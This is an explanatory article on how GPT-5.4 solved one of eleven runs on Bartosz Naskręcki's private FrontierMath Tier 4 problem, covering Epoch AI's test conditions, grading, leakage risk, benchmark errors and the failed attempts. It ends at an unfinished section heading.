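# GPT-5.4's one correct solution in eleven attempts at Naskręcki's problem, and how it was checked

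## The problem and the test it was written for

In March 2026, OpenAI's large language model GPT-5.4 solved a research-level mathematics problem that the Polish mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki had written to test AI systems. It reached the right answer in one of eleven separate attempts. No AI model had solved the problem before.

Naskręcki's problem comes from FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions for comparing AI models) that the research organisation Epoch AI runs and OpenAI funded. In March 2026 it contained 350 problems in four tiers of difficulty. Tiers 1 to 3 held 300, and Tier 4, added in the summer of 2025, held the 50 hardest. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, two of the Tier 4 problems are public samples and 48 are private, and Epoch's published scores normally come from the private ones. Naskręcki's problem was one of those 48.

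### Tier 4 and its authors

Tier 4 took shape at a meeting in Berkeley, California, in May 2025. The mathematical physicist Yang-Hui He, who wrote problems there, recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that Epoch flew in thirty people for the task. Each problem was to be one that a professional mathematician would work on, or would hand to a collaborator, an advanced postdoc or an exceptionally gifted graduate student. *AI co-mathematician* (2026), a paper on an AI system for research mathematics, repeats Epoch's description of the problems as "short-term research projects". Epoch thought that AI might be unable to solve some of them for decades. AI took about a year to solve most of them, and by autumn 2026 the best public models were solving some 90%, by He's account. GPT-5.4's result came in March 2026, while scores were still rising steeply.

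As Yang-Hui He remembers it, the answer to each question, however abstract, had to be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits, so nobody would need to read and check a proof. This made such a large test practical. Epoch AI describes the format more loosely, saying the answer is often an integer but can be another kind of mathematical expression.

A public sample by the number theorist Ken Ono shows what such a problem looks like. It starts with two functions, one defined by an infinite sum and the other by an infinite product. The solver has to find the smallest prime that satisfies four conditions, take a limit of an expression in the two functions at a point that depends on that prime, build a polynomial from the limit, and substitute numbers into the polynomial. The answer is a single integer of about seventy digits. The solution uses several pieces of theory, and a mistake in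 any of them would probably make the answer wrong.

Naskręcki was the only Pole among the thirty. He specialises in number theory and algebraic geometry, and took his doctorate in 2014. He then held research posts in Bayreuth, Bristol and Warsaw, according to the speaker's biography in AI Safety Poland's *Mathematical discovery in the age of AI* (2026). He works at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, where he was Vice-Dean of the Faculty of Mathematics and Computer Science in 2025, and, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Dr Naskręcki* (2026), also at the Centre for Credible AI at the Warsaw University of Technology. He had thought about AI in mathematics well before GPT-5.4, and wrote a commentary on the subject with Ono for *Nature Physics*, which Adam Mickiewicz University announced in *Mathematical discoveries in the age of artificial intelligence*. He had also done other work for Epoch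 AI, which contracted him to give his impressions of a model from the company xAI for *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*. His account of what GPT-5.4 did is therefore an expert's, but not entirely independent.

In July 2025, Naskręcki had a low opinion of such models. "AI is still like a very advanced calculator," he said in an article from his university, carried by Research in Poland (2025). He said it could perform complex calculations but did not understand deep mathematics. Scores at the time gave his view some support. The article reports a score of 6.3% for the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini. Its wording suggests 6.3% of all 350 problems, but the figure appears to be a Tier 4 score, since three of that tier's 48 private problems is 6.25%. In August, the count of solved problems was four out of 50, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish mathematician helps craft ultra-hard exam to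 test AI’s limits* (2025).

Naskręcki also gave an interview to the Polish press agency PAP in 2025, which appeared in English as Science in Poland's *Polish mathematician reveals secrets behind AI test that no human could pass*. He called AI brilliant at combining existing knowledge and expected it to answer most of the benchmark within two or three years, but he thought it could not create new concepts. The story of conversion that journalists later built around his calculator remark is therefore a little too simple.

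### What is public about the problem

Naskręcki cannot publish the problem because Epoch still uses it to test new models. Almost everything outsiders know about its content comes from *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, an anonymised report on the eleven attempts. Naskręcki produced the report with the AI program Claude Code, and Epoch approved it for release.

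Naskręcki's problem comes from arithmetic algebraic geometry. Algebraic geometers study the shapes that polynomial equations define, such as the circle defined by x² + y² = 1. In the arithmetic branch, they study solutions restricted to, for example, whole numbers, fractions, or remainders after division by a prime. The task is to find the exact value of a sum over a family of algebraic objects, and the answer is a large integer. Naskręcki does not disclose what the objects are, how many there are, or what quantity is summed. He told Science in Poland that he wanted a number so large that a model could not hit on it by accident.

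Naskręcki's solution fills 13 dense pages. In the report he divides it into seven steps and names each by its role. The names below are his, and the explanations give only the ordinary meaning of the words.

- S1, structural decomposition: identify a relevant structure of lower dimension, meaning one with fewer independent directions, as a curve has fewer than a surface.
- S2, invariant computation: determine a key number that belongs to the objects. An invariant is a property that survives when one rewrites an object in an equivalent form. The number of holes in a surface is a familiar example.
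- S3, deep geometric structure: recognise that the objects belong to a special class. Whatever mathematicians have proved about the class then holds for these objects too.
- S4, associated objects: derive explicit auxiliary objects, helpers that carry information about the originals.
- S5, counting formula: express the count that the problem needs in terms of data from the helpers.
- S6, constraint classification: determine which subsets satisfy the problem's conditions. Naskręcki does not specify what they are subsets of.
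- S7, global cancellation: use symmetry to simplify the final calculation. A far simpler case is the sum of all whole numbers from −100 to 100, where each number cancels its opposite and the total is zero without any adding up.

The later steps depend on the earlier ones; for instance, the formula in S5 requires the helpers from S4. But S1 to S7 are the stages of one solution, and there may be another way to reach the same integer.

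Naskręcki thought that a mathematician with a doctorate would need at least a month just to devise an approach to the problem. Epoch AI's estimates for FrontierMath as a whole are much lower, at several hours for a typical problem and several days for the hardest. Epoch has in mind a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics, which may explain part of the gap. Neither Naskręcki nor Epoch cites a timed trial.

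Naskręcki knew the answer to his problem before he submitted it, so the problem was hard but not open. Epoch requires an answer from every Tier 4 author so that it can check a model's submission against it. As far as anyone can tell, GPT-5.4 still had to find its own way to the answer, because the organisers had told Naskręcki to design a completely new problem with no solution online. Epoch keeps a separate collection of open problems. GPT-5.4 Pro, a more expensive version of the model, solved none of them in the tests run for Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Yang-Hui He reports that by the autumn of 2026 AI systems had solved ten of 49, half the time together with people.

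### The "20 years"

Many news stories presented the result as the solution to a 20-year problem. The number comes from Naskręcki's post on X on 5 March 2026, where he described the eerie feeling of seeing an algorithm solve "a task one has curated for about 20 years". The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported this as nearly two decades spent crafting the problem. *GPT-5.4 Cracked a 20-Year Math Problem*, on the commentary site Garry's List, described it as two decades of building a problem that no AI could touch.

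That cannot be literally true, because FrontierMath began in late 2024, and Naskręcki said in a later post that the Tier 4 problems were submitted in May 2025. GPT-5.4 solved his problem about ten months after it was submitted.

The knowledge behind the problem is much older than the problem itself. In 2025 Polskie Radio wrote of expertise from 15 years of research. Naskręcki told PAP that he had put everything he had learned in his years of study and work into the problem, and he called it "essentially my buried scientific work". Fifteen years before 2025, he won a prize for a student paper. If he also counted his earlier years of study, he could easily have arrived at "about 20", but this is a guess. Either way, "curated" is a reasonable word for ideas that he developed over a long time and only recently turned into an exam question.

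According to Garry's List, Naskręcki proved the underlying result about eight years earlier in a paper he never published, "spiced it up" for the benchmark, and tried it on o4-mini-high (o4-mini at a high reasoning setting) to make sure that current models would fail. Much of this is plausible. An unpublished paper would fit the phrase "buried scientific work". The question writers at Berkeley did try their questions on the strongest available models, in incognito mode so that the models could not memorise them, and then made the questions harder. They threw out many proposals when a model found the right track too quickly. But the eight years, the spicing up and the test on o4-mini-high do not appear in Naskręcki's report, the 2025 interviews or the two posts that Garry's List reproduces, so for this problem those details remain second-hand.

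### The model and the terms of the test

GPT-5.4 is a reasoning model. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI trains such models to produce a long internal chain of thought before they answer, and to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes as they reason. The amount of reasoning is adjustable, and Naskręcki's problem was solved by GPT-5.4 (xhigh), the model at its highest setting.

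GPT-5.4 Pro is a separate offering for people who want, in OpenAI's words, "maximum performance on complex tasks". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, called it by far the most expensive thing available. It is easy to confuse with GPT-5.4 (xhigh), because Epoch AI announced a first for each of them at the same time. GPT-5.4 (xhigh) solved Naskręcki's problem in one of ten additional runs that Epoch made on the whole of Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a different Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, and it seems to have done so by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

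A run is one complete try at a problem, made with no memory of earlier runs and ending in one submitted answer. During a run, the model works inside a scaffold, the software that supplies the problem and instructions, provides tools, enforces limits and collects the answer. In Epoch AI's standard scaffold, the main tool executes Python code and the main limit is one million tokens. Tokens are the units of text a model reads and writes, each roughly a short word or part of a longer one, so a million of them would fill several thick books. Naskręcki labels the eleven runs "Iter 1" to "Iter 10" and "Final", and "Final" is the one with the correct answer.

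## What counted as an attempt

### One run from start to finish

Epoch AI gives every model the same published instructions for FrontierMath, followed by the problem. The same wording appears in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which describes the corrected benchmark of June 2026, so GPT-5.4 very probably received the same instructions in March.

A run begins when the model receives this prompt, which also states the type of answer expected, such as an integer. The model then works alone, and can reason in text, execute Python code and submit an answer. Epoch advises it to start with a high-level plan, consider different approaches, summarise its findings from time to time and check its answer before submitting.

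To use Python, the model sends code to a computer and gets back whatever the code prints. The tool keeps nothing between calls, so to reuse an earlier result the model must compute it again or copy it in from the printed output. Each call can run for at most 30 seconds on ordinary hardware. Besides Python's standard library, the model has eight mathematical and scientific packages, including galois, which does arithmetic in finite fields, the number systems that generalise remainders after division by a prime. It does not have the specialist programs that many number theorists use, such as Magma, SageMath and PARI/GP. GPT-5.4 could therefore test its ideas on small cases, which Naskręcki says it did in all eleven runs, but it had to program much of the specialised mathematics itself.

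The other main constraint is length, with a hard limit of 1,000,000 tokens that covers both what the model reads and what it writes. Once the count reaches 660,000, the model has to submit an answer in its next message, which leaves a margin of 340,000 tokens to finish that message. A model that crosses the hard limit without submitting scores zero.

Until November 2025 the budget was 100,000 tokens, a tenth of this limit. Epoch raised it because models were running out more and more often. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), the older model GPT-5 exceeded the old limit on 3% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3, but never ran out with ten times as many tokens. Naskręcki estimates that GPT-5.4 used roughly 100,000 tokens or more for reasoning in each run on his problem, so the old budget would probably have been too small.

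The model submits its one answer as a short Python function, which Epoch's software runs for up to 30 seconds before comparing the result with the reference answer. The function can contain a finished number or code that calculates one, so a model can submit a calculation without ever having seen its result. The correct run ended this way. Naskręcki reports that the model could not run its code for the full-sized problem during the session. The reason is unclear, because the Python tool and the final check have the same 30-second limit. Perhaps the model was forced to submit before it could call the tool again.

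A correct answer earns one point and a wrong or missing answer earns zero, so a model that is stuck loses nothing by guessing. All eleven runs on Naskręcki's problem ended with a submitted answer, so none of the ten failures came from a crash or an exhausted budget. Technical faults sometimes count against a model on this benchmark. When Epoch tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on Tier 4, it marked three of the 48 problems wrong because the connection to the model kept failing.

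### Where the number eleven comes from

Epoch AI made its ten "additional" runs on Tier 4 to calculate a pass@10 score, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in ten tries. The word "additional" implies an earlier run through the problems, which would bring the total to the eleven attempts in Naskręcki's report. Neither Epoch nor Naskręcki states this sum, but the inference is fairly safe.

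If this account is right, Epoch chose the number of attempts to score the model, rather than singling out Naskręcki's problem and repeating it until the model succeeded. There would still have been eleven attempts if GPT-5.4 had solved the problem on the second.

The count of eleven attempts covers only GPT-5.4 at the xhigh setting. Epoch described the problem as one that no model had solved before, so earlier models and GPT-5.4 Pro had also failed on it. Nobody has published the total number of AI attempts, but many announcements of AI mathematics don't give even one model's count. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, take up the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI's successes on open problems and keep quiet about the failures, which makes the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator".

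The correct run was one of the additional ten, so the first pass must have failed, and its transcript must be among those Naskręcki labels Iter 1 to Iter 10. The correct run could have come anywhere from second to eleventh. If Epoch ran several passes at the same time, there may be no clear order.

"Final" may therefore be a label that Naskręcki chose afterwards. He gives a total transcript length (26,128 lines) only for Iter 1 to Iter 10, and he calls the correct run the "Final Solution". Both details would make sense if he had kept the successful transcript apart from the ten failures.

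### Why "on the 11th attempt" is misleading

Some outlets took the label "run 11" to mean that the run happened eleventh. *Mathematician spends 20 years building 'unsolvable' problem* (Sharma, 2026), a short item for the Indian news app Inshorts, has a headline saying that GPT-5.4 "cracks it on 11th attempt". The text below it correctly reports one success in 11 attempts, as does NDTV's article. The subtitle on Garry's List is "Run 11 proved him wrong." The mistake is understandable, since Naskręcki himself wrote of "run 11" on X and uses the word "iteration" throughout his report, which often means a round that improves on the last.

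None of the runs had any memory of the others, so they did not build on one another in this way. According to Naskręcki, all eleven took place under identical conditions. They differed because of chance. A language model writes one token at a time and normally picks each one at random from several likely continuations, favouring the likelier ones. A different choice early on can lead to a different plan and, many thousands of tokens later, a different answer.

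The results show no sign of learning either. Naskręcki scored each run from 0 to 7 according to how many steps of his own solution the model had found. Iter 9 scored 4.5 and Iter 10 only 0.5, the joint lowest score, so even if the labels follow the order in time, the model was not closing in on the answer. All eleven runs, including the correct one, also used the first 20 to 30% of their tokens on the same three opening steps, which a model that remembered its earlier attempts would not have needed to repeat.

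When runs are independent and conditions are identical, a single success is equally likely to fall in any position. If it had come first, newspapers could have reported that GPT-5.4 solved the problem on its first attempt, but the model would have been no more capable. A twelfth run would carry nothing over from the earlier runs and would have the same chance of success as each of them.

In one long session, the model could have looked back at ten failures and avoided the ideas behind them. It can do the same with failed approaches within a single run, where it can try one, test it on small cases, drop it and try another. An attempt in Epoch's sense may therefore contain many false starts, and it ends only when the model submits its answer or runs out of tokens.

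GPT-5.4's attempts also differed from those of a student who is told that an answer is wrong and tries again. That student has learned something, even without a further hint. GPT-5.4 got no such message. It submitted zero in both Iter 2 and Iter 3, which a student who knew that zero was wrong would be unlikely to do.

Some AI systems for mathematics pass notes between runs, so that one copy of a model can start from what another has found. The runs in Epoch's test did not share notes. In Iter 9, GPT-5.4 fully worked out the auxiliary objects that Naskręcki calls step S4, which it did in no other failed run, but the other runs could not use this result. With shared notes, a success would be the joint result of all the runs that contributed to it, and "one in eleven" would no longer describe the chance that a single run succeeds.

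### How many tokens the runs used

The two public estimates of the tokens used differ widely. Naskręcki's report gives about 100,000 or more reasoning tokens per run, or at least roughly 1.1 million for all eleven. Garry's List attributes to him an estimate of 5 to 15 million tokens for all eleven, or about 450,000 to 1.4 million per run.

The upper end of this estimate is higher than Epoch's limits allow, since eleven runs of at most 1,000,000 tokens each cannot use more than 11 million. Because the model has to submit once it reaches 660,000 tokens, the real total was probably not much above 7.3 million, even if every run went that far. Naskręcki could have reached a higher number by counting the same text again each time the software fed it back to the model, but this is speculation.

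The lower end is possible and does not strictly contradict the report, since "100,000 or more" is only a minimum. The two figures may also measure different things. Epoch's limit includes the problem, the prompt and the Python tool's output, while the report's figure is for reasoning alone. OpenAI also usually shows outsiders a summary of its models' reasoning instead of the full text, so someone working from transcripts may see much less than the model produced.

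The transcripts of Iter 1 to Iter 10 average 2,613 lines, which allows a rough check. At 100,000 tokens per run, each line would average about 38 tokens, or a couple of dozen words. At 450,000, it would average about 170 tokens, the length of a good-sized paragraph. The lower figure therefore seems to fit Naskręcki's transcripts better, and the higher one may be his guess at everything the model processed. Epoch AI gave no token counts when it announced the result. Each run probably used between 100,000 and 1,000,000 tokens, and the public evidence does not narrow this much further.

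### Whether the model had internet access

In a post on X that Garry's List reproduces, Naskręcki wrote that the model "usually has no direct access to the literature", then that the algorithm "has access to the internet, and can build tools". These remarks are hard to reconcile. In his report he mentions only that the model could execute code, and the prompt that Epoch AI publishes includes no web search tool.

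Epoch's other tests also suggest that GPT-5.4 (xhigh) worked without web search. In October 2025, Epoch AI said that ChatGPT Agent was the only model in its collection of runs on Tiers 1 to 3 that could search the web, and that it planned to experiment with adding search. Some other models could search when Epoch's staff tested them by hand in the companies' own web apps, and Epoch disclosed this. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes one such test, of GPT-5 Pro and two competitors, and distinguishes it from a later run on "our usual scaffold". Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro on the ChatGPT website after technical trouble with its scaffold. Epoch mentioned no manual testing when it announced the GPT-5.4 results. Epoch built a scaffold with web search for its collection of open problems, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* lists the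 search tool alongside Python and a command line.

However, GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have found the 2011 preprint in the same round of tests, which suggests a web search, although the model may have remembered the paper from its training. The Python tool could also have provided web access, because Python's standard library can download web pages if the computer has a network connection. Epoch does not specify in the prompt whether the computer has one.

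GPT-5.4 (xhigh) probably had no search tool when it solved the problem. Naskręcki may have been describing what such models can do in general.

Epoch AI considers web search valid on FrontierMath, because the problems are not public and solvers may look up mathematical papers. Search can still affect the result. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 that no other model had solved, and Epoch AI thought search was the likely reason, since some problems require adapting rather obscure knowledge. If GPT-5.4 worked offline, it had to recall the theorems it needed or derive them.

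## What counted as a correct solution

Epoch's software compared GPT-5.4's numerical answer with the reference answer, and that comparison alone decided the score. Naskręcki also read how the model had reached the number, and his opinion is the main reason for outsiders to believe the mathematics behind it was good.

### The automatic check

The grader, the part of Epoch AI's software that marks answers, runs the submitted function and checks that its output exactly matches the correct answer. Python stores integers of any length exactly, so every digit has to be right, even in an answer of twenty or seventy digits. Epoch tells the model to explain its reasoning before it submits, but the explanation doesn't affect the score, so a run can pass despite a faulty argument or fail because of a single slip in the last line of code.

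In the correct run, the model may have received its point without having seen the answer. Naskręcki reports that it could not run its code for the full-sized problem, so the grader may have been the first to calculate the number. This is only an inference, and the equal time limits are evidence against it, because code that finishes in the grader should also finish in the model's Python tool.

Several explanations are possible. A program that needs almost exactly 30 seconds can fail once and succeed the next time. The model may have tried a slow version, then improved it and submitted the faster one untested. It may have been running out of tokens, which Naskręcki lists among the model's difficulties. However, his estimate of 100,000 or more tokens per run could be far below the 660,000 at which Epoch forces a submission. Or his remark may not fit the correct run exactly, since he offers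 it as one reason for the doubts the model expressed in all eleven runs.

It still seems likely that the model submitted a method and Epoch's computer calculated the result. Epoch's rules allow this, and the answer counts in full.

### Naskręcki's reading

Naskręcki worked from Epoch's reports on the runs and had his own 13-page solution to compare them with. He gave the first verdict on 5 March, when he wrote on X that the solution was "very nice, clean, and feels almost human". NDTV and others quoted that post. In a later post, which Garry's List reproduced, he called the correct run "good mathematics written in a nice way", but added that someone would have to typeset it properly to make it truly readable.

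The detailed comparison is in the anonymised report he released with the later post. The correct run gets full marks there for all seven steps of his solution, and is the only run with full marks for S7, the use of symmetry to simplify the final calculation.

His verdict deserves more weight than the seven out of seven because it is a specialist's opinion of a text he had read, on a problem he knew better than anyone. The marks come from a document he described as a "semi-automatic summary" and a very basic overview, and he does not specify whether he or Claude Code assigned them. The conclusions also include the statement that the model "fails to discover" S7 independently, which contradicts the full mark for the correct run unless that statement refers only to the ten failures.

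Epoch published a response from Naskręcki when it announced the result. Garry's List quotes fuller remarks, possibly from the same response, without citing a source. In them he mentions a "very nice pattern" that relates the arithmetic of the problem to its geometry, and "one very nice summation trick". According to Garry's List's paraphrase, the trick let the model avoid the most advanced mathematical machinery. "This isn't a bad hack," he said, and he found the overall solution very impressive.

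This praise seems at first to conflict with his report, where he writes that the correct answer came "via executable code—not analytic derivation". An analytic derivation would use algebra and theory to work out the value on paper. GPT-5.4 instead used a program to compute it.

A program can contain a good deal of mathematics. Suppose someone wants the sum of all whole numbers up to a trillion that are divisible by 3 or 5. A crude program would go through the numbers one at a time and take far too long. A better one would add up the multiples of 3 and the multiples of 5 with the standard formula for evenly spaced numbers, then subtract the multiples of 15, which it had counted twice. It would finish at once because its author had worked out the shortcut beforehand. GPT-5.4's program was probably of the second kind, on a much larger scale. Checking every object in the family would presumably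 take far longer than 30 seconds, so the model had to find a way to shrink the calculation, and the summation trick may have been part of it.

According to Garry's List, the model used the trick to "extrapolate" a path to the solution. This could also mean that GPT-5.4 noticed a pattern in small cases and assumed that it continued. Its program could then return the right integer without any proof that the pattern holds. Naskręcki does not call the solution a proof in any of the remarks quoted here, and Epoch did not ask for one.

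The full marks are also a little hard to reconcile with the claim that the model avoided the heaviest theory. Step S3, for example, is recognising a "deep geometric structure". Perhaps the model reached the same intermediate results with less advanced methods, or recognised the structure and used known facts about it without working through the theory behind them. Either approach could reasonably earn the credit.

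Naskręcki's review is warmer than the comments Epoch AI relayed from two other problem authors after earlier OpenAI models solved their Tier 4 problems. Ken Ono was generally favourable about a solution to one of his problems but found the written explanation somewhat lacking in rigour. Jay Pantone judged the solutions to two of his problems valid but noted that both relied on numerical shortcuts he had not intended.

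### A lucky guess or a leaked answer

Naskręcki made the answer very large to prevent guessing, and this almost certainly worked. Suppose the answer has 20 digits and a model already knows it to within 7%, roughly as close as the best wrong answers came. That range still contains more than a billion billion whole numbers, so eleven random picks would have almost no chance of including the right one. In October 2025, Epoch AI similarly estimated that random guessing on Tiers 1 to 3 would have an expected score of about zero.

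Luck could still have played a part earlier in the run, since a model can assume an unproved pattern, or choose between two plausible formulas, and happen to be right. GPT-5.4 called its own correct result "our best guess", which would fit a lucky guess. The exact match confirms that the program gave the right value for this case, but not that the model had good reasons for every step.

A leak is harder to rule out. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch withholds the other 20 so that it can test OpenAI's models independently. Garry's List puts Naskręcki's problem among the 20 but gives no source, and neither Epoch's announcement nor Naskręcki's report settles this. Without further information, the chance that any given private problem is among those withheld is 20 in 48, or about 42%.

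Epoch has used "held out" in more than one sense. For the original 300 problems, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes a set of 50 for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. For Tier 4, Epoch's wording implies that OpenAI receives neither. Epoch still sends the statements to a developer's computers whenever it tests a model through the developer's online service. For data security, it ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers. But a statement without its solution would not have given GPT-5.4 the answer.

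If Naskręcki's problem is one of the 28, the main safeguard is a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not use the benchmark material to train its models. Epoch cited the agreement, and acknowledged OpenAI's access to much of the benchmark, in a comment that appears with *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* attributes the statement to Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch. He was writing before Tier 4 existed, so the agreement may not cover Naskręcki's problem. Outsiders also cannot check whether OpenAI has kept it.

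The scores give no sign that OpenAI broke the agreement. GPT-5.4 Pro solved seven of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see (25%) and 11 of the 20 that it could not (55%). GPT-5.2 Pro, an earlier model, solved five and ten of them, respectively. Training on the solutions should have produced the opposite pattern. The comparison is rough, because the held-out problems may be easier, and Epoch found that the difference for GPT-5.4 Pro was not statistically significant. Averages also can't rule out that OpenAI trained on the solution to a particular problem.

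The eleven runs on Naskręcki's problem are better evidence that GPT-5.4 had not memorised the answer. A model that knew the integer could have submitted it directly, but GPT-5.4 gave ten wrong answers, two of them zero, and succeeded once, with a program whose result it had apparently never seen. It might have partly remembered the idea of a leaked solution, recalling it in one run and missing it in ten, but there is no evidence that a solution was in its training data.

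### An error in the reference answer

Epoch's problems turned out to contain many more errors than it had estimated. When it first released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% had a serious fault, either a fatally ambiguous statement or a mistake in the answer key or the checking program. In October 2025, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a later AI-assisted review of the whole benchmark had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them thoroughly.

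The final figure was higher still, at 42% of the problems. On 12 June, Epoch AI released a corrected version that addressed these errors, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as "small but critical". In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven, affecting 38% in total. It has not named these problems, so Naskręcki's may have been corrected, removed or left unchanged.

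Expert vetting had evidently missed a great deal. Epoch AI had planned a panel of judges from several branches of mathematics to assess the problems in their own fields at the meeting where the authors finalised Tier 4. It is unclear how thoroughly the judges checked the answers. A proper check could have meant solving each problem again.

Even so, the chance that Naskręcki's reference answer was wrong in March must be far below 38%. He and GPT-5.4 got the same huge integer, apparently by somewhat different methods. If his answer had been wrong, the model would have had to make a mistake that led to exactly the same number.

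Errors on this benchmark usually make correct work look wrong. In one of the public problems, several models gave the answer 281,718,171,540, which did not match the reference. The problem statement contained a mistake, and the models had correctly solved the problem as written. In January 2026, Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One was in the grader, and fixing it gave five models credit for answers they had already submitted. The other was in the problem statement, so Epoch gave the corrected version to every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and two solved it. After the revision in June, scores rose across the board.

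Naskręcki and the model could have made the same mistake. Epoch AI reported that one Tier 4 author thinks models fail his problem because they make a plausible assumption and never try to prove it. Human mathematicians do this too, and if Naskręcki and the model had overlooked the same exceptional case, their answers would still have matched. Such a mistake is unlikely, though, because Naskręcki is an expert and the problem is on the subject of his own research. An ambiguous problem statement would matter less here, because matching answers suggest that he and the model read the question the same way.

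### An unintended shortcut

A model can reach the right answer without doing the intended work. GPT-5.4 Pro solved the other new Tier 4 problem, apparently with the help of the 2011 preprint (a paper circulated before review by a journal). Epoch AI permits this, and finding an obscure paper and seeing how it applies is a real research skill. But the problem's author presumably wanted to test whether a model could do the work that the preprint made unnecessary, and the correct answer is weaker evidence of that. Similarly, the models used numerical methods to avoid part of the work Pantone had in mind for his problems.

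GPT-5.4 (xhigh) also seems to have avoided some of the intended work on Naskręcki's problem by using the summation trick. In this case, Naskręcki knows about the shortcut and approves of it, but he cannot easily know where it came from. He has not mentioned any paper that the model relied on, and as a specialist he would have a good chance of recognising one. However, the other problem's author was presumably a specialist too, and had missed a preprint that bore directly on the question. The trick may be GPT-5.4's own idea or an adaptation of something in its training data, and it is impossible to tell which from the public evidence.

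The origin of the trick doesn't affect the score. It matters more for Naskręcki's description of the model as a tool that understands his idea "on par with the top experts in the field". A model that finds an easier way to the answer has shown ingenuity, but not necessarily that it understands the theory it avoided.

### Checks with no public record

No second expert has publicly assessed the correct run. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe a fuller review of other AI solutions. They tested four AI systems on ten research problems whose human proofs were unpublished, and recruited 30 specialists to grade the results. At least two referees read each of the 39 AI solutions, without knowing which system had written it. The team released the problems, the solutions, the referees' reports and the systems' logs.

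First Proof's referees found that the AI solutions tended to treat routine parts of an argument in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest steps, a weakness that a check of the final answer could easily miss. Some cited "standard arguments" for a key claim, or papers that did not contain the results in question. GPT-5.4's correct run may have had similar gaps. Naskręcki was well placed to notice them, but his published comments are brief and mostly about how much he liked the solution.

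Secrecy makes it harder to arrange a second reader, but not impossible. The Decoder reports that mathematicians who contributed to FrontierMath signed non-disclosure agreements. Another specialist could read the transcript under similar terms. Epoch might need OpenAI's consent, because its contract for the original 300 problems bars it from sharing questions and answers without OpenAI's written permission, and the same condition may apply to Tier 4.

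A variation on the problem would be another useful test. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem by Joel Hass, he suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too. This is good evidence that the first answer wasn't luck. Neither Epoch nor Naskręcki has reported a similar follow-up for Naskręcki's problem. They could run one in private and publish only the outcome.

The most rigorous check would be a formal proof, written in a language that lets a computer verify every logical step. Someone would first have to translate the problem into that language, along with any underlying theory not already available in it, and then fill any gaps in GPT-5.4's solution. Epoch could keep the formal proof private too and announce only that it had passed. There is no public sign that anyone has tried to write one.

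Keeping the problem secret rules out only one check, which is releasing the transcript. The transcript would reveal the problem and a way to solve it, and developers could train new models on both, deliberately or by accident. Naskręcki wrote that he could not share details of any of the eleven attempts for this reason. First Proof avoids this risk by preparing new problems for each batch, but Epoch wants to reuse its problems for years. Epoch is more open about its open problems, which have no answer to protect. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that two users later got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve one of them, and Epoch published the full transcript.

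## What the ten failed attempts got right

Epoch AI's software gave all ten failed runs zero points, but GPT-5.4 did much better in some than in others. In three it barely got past the opening of Naskręcki's solution, and in four it found more than half. Naskręcki's report is the only detailed public record of these differences, and it contains several mistakes.

### Partial progress and nearly correct answers

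Partial progress here means finding some of the ideas that lead to a solution. An attempt can be "nearly correct" because its number is close to the right one or because its solution contains only a small mistake, and the two have little to do with each other. The closest wrong number that Naskręcki lists, from Iter 10, was 6.4% too high, but the model found only parts of his first two steps in that run. The model got furthest in Iter 9, but he does not mention how far off that answer was.

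An answer 6.4% too high is wrong by the second or third digit. Its closeness suggests that the model had roughly estimated the sum, which it could do from small cases without understanding the problem.

For a mathematician, it matters more whether someone could repair the solution. The First Proof referees had to judge this when they graded AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems. If they were unsure how serious a gap was, Abouzaid and colleagues asked them to imagine a mathematician from the field fixing it. A solution needed only minor revisions, and passed, if the referee was confident enough in the fix not to need to review it. Otherwise it needed major revisions and failed. None of GPT-5.4's ten failures looks like a pass by this standard. Even in Iter 9, the model had only part of two steps and nothing of the last one.

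*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) sets out a basic scale for Olympiad proofs. A correct proof gets 7 points, an almost correct one gets 6, and a mostly incorrect one with some relevant results gets 1. The basic scale has no scores between 1 and 6, though graders may use them. Naskręcki also scores from 0 to 7, but he awards points for ideas found, so an attempt he gives a 5 could easily get a 1 on the Olympiad scale.

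GPT-5.4 often makes some progress on a problem without solving it. For their benchmark *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians write research-level problems and grade AI proofs of them, and they have since extended the benchmark to newer models. GPT-5.4 completely solved 49% of the problems, made minor or major progress on 42%, and made no progress on 9%.

Incomplete work can be valuable in research. OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October 2026. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. A special case is a finished result about a narrower question, and other mathematicians can build on it. A partial idea in a failed benchmark run is much less useful, particularly when outsiders aren't allowed to read the transcript.

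### How far the model got in each run

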